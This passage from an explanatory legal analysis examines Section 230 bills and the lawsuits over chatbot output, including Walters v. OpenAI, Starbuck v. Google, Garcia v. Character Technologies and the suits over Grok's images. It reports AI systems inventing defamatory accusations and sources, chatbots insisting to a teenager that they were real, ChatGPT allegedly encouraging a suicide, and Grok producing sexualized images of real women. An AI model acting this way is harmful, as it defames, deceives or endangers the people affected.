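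The signatories also worried about state law. A bill in the Texas House in March 2023 would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion drugs. Section 230 would have blocked the state from enforcing it against a website that merely hosted such information, but the signatories argued that under S. 1993 the state could have enforced it against any site that offered generative AI tools or used them for moderation. They again read "involves" very broadly, but a site that used AI to moderate posts containing such information would have reason to worry.

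A narrower bill could have avoided most of these problems by removing protection only where the AI contributed to what made the content unlawful. Similarly, according to written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Section 230 should not protect the provider of a generative AI system from claims over the system's own output, but may still protect a platform that hosts posts its users made with AI.

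If Wyden and Cox are right about the current law, the bill was also largely unnecessary for its main target, invented accusations, and would mostly have affected quotations, recommendations and moderation. Their reading would also weaken the prediction in R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* that the bill could stop a digital revolution "before it starts", because the bill could do that much damage to chatbot companies only if Section 230 protects them now. Still, a clear statutory rule would have saved plaintiffs the cost of litigating whether it does. The sponsors described the bill inconsistently. Its official title says that it would "waive" immunity, which implies that some exists, while Hawley's office later said that it would "clarify" that there is none.

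### The attempt to pass it without a vote

Hawley asked the Senate on 13 December 2023 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but allows a single senator to block the request. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Hawley's office, 2023) and *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (Washington Examiner, 2023) both confirm the attempt and the objection.

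Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, complained that the committee had not held a hearing on the bill or debated it. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad and said he was open to using liability against large technology companies in a more targeted way. But he did not want to start "unleashing trial lawyers to sue the living daylights out of every technology company" while the United States was competing with China. His objection is therefore not evidence of whether the existing law protects chatbots. The bill never got out of committee, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists it as having died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

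### Later bills

Members of the next Congress had introduced more than a dozen bills to repeal or change Section 230 by February 2026, according to KLCC. Two of them would repeal it entirely. The PROTECT Act, from Representative Jimmy Patronis, would do so immediately, and the Sunset Section 230 Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham, would do so two years after becoming law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 March 2026 to let the section expire.

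Section 230 was still in force in November 2026, when the Ninth Circuit applied it in Doe v. Facebook. Repeal would remove the defense from every chatbot suit, including those over accurate quotations, but it would also end the protection for user posts, which Wyden still supports. Two nearly identical bills called the Algorithm Accountability Act are narrower. They would limit the protection that certain social media platforms receive, and would probably do little for someone suing over a chatbot's answer.

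Other bills would create new grounds for suing. The Senate unanimously passed the Defiance Act on 13 January 2026, during the controversy over Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026), the bill would let victims of sexually explicit AI images made without their consent sue those responsible for creating them. A victim who sued xAI instead of the user would probably still have to show that the company counted as a creator. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim for the harm they cause. The claim could be based on a chatbot's design, so the plaintiff would not have to show that a particular answer was defamatory.

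The Congressional Research Service warned in 2023 that even if Congress passes a law making AI companies liable, courts may still allow a Section 230 defense unless the law includes an exception. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

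## How suits over chatbot output have been decided

Congress has left the courts to decide whether Section 230 covers chatbot output, and so far they have seldom had to. Judge Seeborg ruled on Section 230 in Bouck, but that case concerned an advertising tool. In the main rulings on what a chatbot told someone, the companies instead argued ordinary tort law, disputing whether the words were defamatory, whether the company was at fault and whether a chatbot app is a product.

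### ChatGPT and Mark Walters

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had the complaint.

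OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the conversation from chat logs and testimony. Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then opened a new chat and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. Riehl entered the link again, and ChatGPT described a suit over embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he tried once more, it named Walters as the defendant.

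The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reproduces ChatGPT's answer, which stated that Walters "is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" and had manipulated bank statements to hide it. Riehl asked for the passage about Walters and later for the whole complaint, and ChatGPT made up both, including a wrong case number. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the real suit had nothing to do with him.

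Riehl had seen several warnings. A line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". In its terms of use, OpenAI told him to check the output, and a later response in the chat included a notice that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. Riehl called the head of the foundation, who told him the accusation was invented, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not get ChatGPT to reproduce the accusation.

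Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court in June 2023. He would have had a strong position on Section 230, because ChatGPT had made an accusation that appeared in no source. But OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in either its first motion to dismiss or the motion it eventually won. OpenAI (2023) argued instead that Riehl had not believed the answer, that the company had not published it, that Walters could not show actual malice and that the court lacked jurisdiction.

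The argument about publication came close to raising the Section 230 question. OpenAI noted that its terms give users ownership of what they generate, and argued that ChatGPT only helps them write a draft. A company could use the same terms to argue that the user is the information content provider. But owning a text is different from creating it, and Riehl had asked for a summary of a real document, not an accusation against his friend.

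OpenAI moved the case to a federal court in Atlanta, which sent it back to state court. On 11 January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court denied the company's third motion to dismiss. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* is one paragraph long and gives no reasons. Walters had argued that what Riehl believed and what OpenAI knew were matters for discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. Cason may have agreed, but her order did not establish that a chatbot's maker can be liable for defamation.

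### Three grounds for summary judgment

After discovery, on 19 May 2025, Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on three grounds.

She found first that the answer had no defamatory meaning. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it as fact, and she held that a reader in Riehl's position could not. She relied partly on ChatGPT's statements that it could not open the link and had no information from the period of the lawsuit (Dori, 2025, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*). She also cited the disclaimers and Riehl's earlier experience of "flat-out fictional" answers. Riehl himself had not believed the accusation. She wrote that this ground "alone" was enough to decide the case (quoted in Thyagarajan, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*).

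Walters had called OpenAI the high-tech version of a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025)). A technology law clinic at New York University, which supported neither side, warned that OpenAI's position would amount to "categorical immunity" for generative AI companies, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). If a standard disclaimer always defeated a defamation claim, companies would hardly need Section 230. Cason's ruling does not go that far, because Riehl also had the real complaint and knew that Walters had never managed the foundation's money. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant has no such knowledge and may well believe the answer despite the disclaimer.

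The second ground was fault. Cason held that Walters was a public figure, since by his own account his program drew 1.2 million listeners every 15 minutes. He therefore had to prove actual malice, but she found that he could not prove even negligence, the lower standard. He had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would sometimes hallucinate. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every error however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination", and Walters did not rebut that testimony.

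Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that measuring care by industry practice is a problem because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the practice, while a smaller company might fall short of it. The New York University clinic proposed a test from product liability instead, under which the plaintiff would have to identify a reasonable design change that would have prevented the false answer. This would give a careful company a defense while still giving a plaintiff a way to prove his case, though he would probably need access to the company's records and his own expert.

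Walters also failed on damages. He conceded in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him. Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. He could not recover presumed damages, which a court awards without proof of harm, partly because the accusation involved a matter of public concern and he had not shown actual malice.

Goldman thought the suit was so weak that others could learn little from it. Cason's reasoning on negligence is the part of her decision most likely to matter in later cases, because every chatbot company knows its model makes mistakes. Her decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the next judge to consider it at length declined to follow it.

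### Starbuck v. Google and the value of a warning

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made about him between August and October, including accusations of sexual assault, a criminal conviction and a part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that the tools invented both the statements and the sources cited for them, and Google has not contended that any of the statements are true. According to Claims Journal, he had earlier sued Meta over a similar claim about the Capitol and later dropped the case.

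In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google moved to dismiss on the grounds that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to anyone else, or actual malice. Google did not raise Section 230 in the motion, and it assumed for the motion's purposes that AI output can be defamatory. Judge Meghan Adams denied the motion in full on 24 July 2026. She took no position on that assumption, so her decision does not establish that a company is liable for what its chatbot makes up.

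Google relied heavily on the Walters decision, but Adams gave several reasons it did not help Google at this stage. Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw. Adams had only a complaint, which did not mention Google's disclaimers, and she refused to assume what they said or who had read them. Delaware law also does not require proof that the reader believed the statement. Finally, Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew its product could hallucinate, whereas Starbuck alleged that Google had deliberately engineered its AI to defame him and had ignored his warnings.

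Delaware's test for dismissal also helped Starbuck. A claim survives there if success is reasonably conceivable, which is a lower bar than the plausibility federal courts require. Adams applied the test generously. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had produced output stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck could not claim the AI's output was habitually false and then rely on it. Adams replied that it was at least possible these statements were true. They will be poor evidence at trial unless Google's records support them, since a chatbot can invent facts about itself as easily as about other people.

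Starbuck's notices to Google are much more promising. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, tagging Google executives, and a Google employee corresponded with him about the problem. He wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. All 22 statements came after the second letter. If the letters identified the same accusations, and the people responsible for the AI's output read the letters and did nothing, Starbuck could show that Google knew the statements were false and let them continue. Walters had no comparable evidence, because OpenAI first heard of the error when he sued.

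As a public figure, Starbuck must still prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence and trace it to particular people in the company. Adams would not rule out that Google's lawyers were among them. The letters are not in the court record, so nobody outside the case knows which statements they listed. Their contents matter because a chatbot may stop repeating one accusation and invent another. A company that knew its AI had falsely placed Starbuck at the Capitol did not necessarily know that the AI would later accuse him of shooting a man in the leg.

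Notice would matter far less if Section 230 applied. In Justice Alito's hypothetical about the rat video, YouTube kept its protection even though it knew the video was false. But when a company creates the content itself, a complaint from the person it defames can help establish actual malice.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-generated search summary that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company could win by proving negligence, without showing what anyone at Google knew. The suit would then test what reasonable care requires of a company whose AI summarizes the web, a question on which Walters offered no evidence.

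### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Plaintiffs in suits over deaths usually claim that the company built a dangerous product, rather than that a chatbot said something false about them. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. He became attached to one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with it. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

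In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all of Garcia's claims proceed except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, as in *Starbuck*.

The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, not a product. The distinction matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable in Florida without having been careless. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected suits blaming violence on video games for that reason. Conway held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or any way to report a problem, and characters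 programmed to seem human.

The division between design and content is easy to apply to an age check but harder to apply to the way a chatbot talks. Garcia complained that the characters stuttered, said "Uhm" and insisted that they were real people. Those are design choices, but users encounter them only as words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That reasoning would let a plaintiff recast many complaints about content as complaints about design.

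Suing over design also makes it less important who wrote each message. A company might cite Doe v. Facebook, in which the Ninth Circuit treated age checks as part of a publisher's role. But Instagram users wrote the messages in that case. Character Technologies would still have to show that someone else provided the messages the Daenerys chatbot sent Sewell.

The company does not seem to have tried to show this when it moved to dismiss. Conway's 49-page order goes through the defendants' arguments and never mentions Section 230. Red Sky Alliance's *AI Chatbot Issues & the 1st Amendment* likewise reports that the company's motion did not address it. Character Technologies could have added the defense in its answer, which Conway ordered it to file by 10 June 2025. The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

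### Protected speech or someone else's content

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that holding it liable would violate its users' right to receive the characters' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what makes "words strung together by an LLM" expressive in the same way. She drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in Moody v. NetChoice, in which Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves moderation to an AI tool.

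The ruling drew criticism from free speech advocates. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got the question wrong. But she had left the question open, and the company could have raised it again with evidence about how people design the characters.

Proof that Character Technologies' staff express ideas through the characters would have weakened any claim the company made to Section 230 protection, because it would have strongly supported treating the characters' words as first-party content. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly about recommendations in Anderson v. TikTok.

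A company can raise both defenses without flatly contradicting itself. Readers have a right to receive a book whoever wrote it, so the company can argue that users have a right to a chatbot's answers and that someone else provided them. Courts also generally allow defendants to plead inconsistent defenses in the alternative. The defenses are harder to combine when a judge asks, as Conway did, whose expression the answers are. Garcia argued that without a person as a speaker there was no speech to protect, and that the defendants "cannot have it both ways" (National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). The company can name its own staff, which weakens a Section 230 defense, or it can name the user or the people who wrote the training data, though they did not write the messages.

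A company can also lose on both the First Amendment and Section 230. Section 230 immunity depends on who created or developed the "information", whether or not anyone meant to express an idea. A court could therefore find that a chatbot's answer is not protected speech, but that the company is still its "information content provider" and so is not immune.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. In its answer that November, OpenAI argued that Section 230 bars their claims, NBC News reported. Raising the defense in an answer preserves it for later without requiring the judge to rule on it. To win on it, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that ChatGPT's replies to Adam came from another information content provider, because the parents are suing over those replies and not over the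 prompts he wrote.

### The suits over Grok's images

Users play a larger role in the suits against xAI. In January 2026, during the controversy that led Senator Wyden to call on the states to act, people whom Grok had depicted in sexualized images, including the writer Ashley St. Clair, began suing the company. In the typical case, a user gives Grok an ordinary photograph of a real woman and asks it to undress her. The user chooses the victim and comes up with the unlawful idea, and Grok produces the picture.

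xAI's best Section 230 argument is that the user is responsible for everything that makes the image unlawful, as with the comments box in Roommates.com. Riehl never asked ChatGPT to accuse Walters, but these users asked for exactly what they got. The plaintiffs can reply that the photograph was harmless until Grok altered it. The woman's nudity is the unlawful part, and Grok generated it. Seeborg's reasoning about Meta's advertising tool in Bouck supports them.

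The court can treat more than one party as the creator of an image, so the user's guilt does not clear xAI. The company would have a much better defense if a user had uploaded an image that was already unlawful and Grok had only brightened or cropped it. X, the social network where many of the pictures appeared, could also claim protection for hosting images that users made elsewhere and posted themselves.

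If Section 230 does not apply, the users' role matters to whether xAI was at fault. xAI can argue that it did not intend what its users did and that they broke its rules. The plaintiffs can argue that a company offering to edit photographs of real people should have expected such requests and could have blocked them with a filter. As in Starbuck, much may depend on when the company learned what its product was doing and how quickly it acted.
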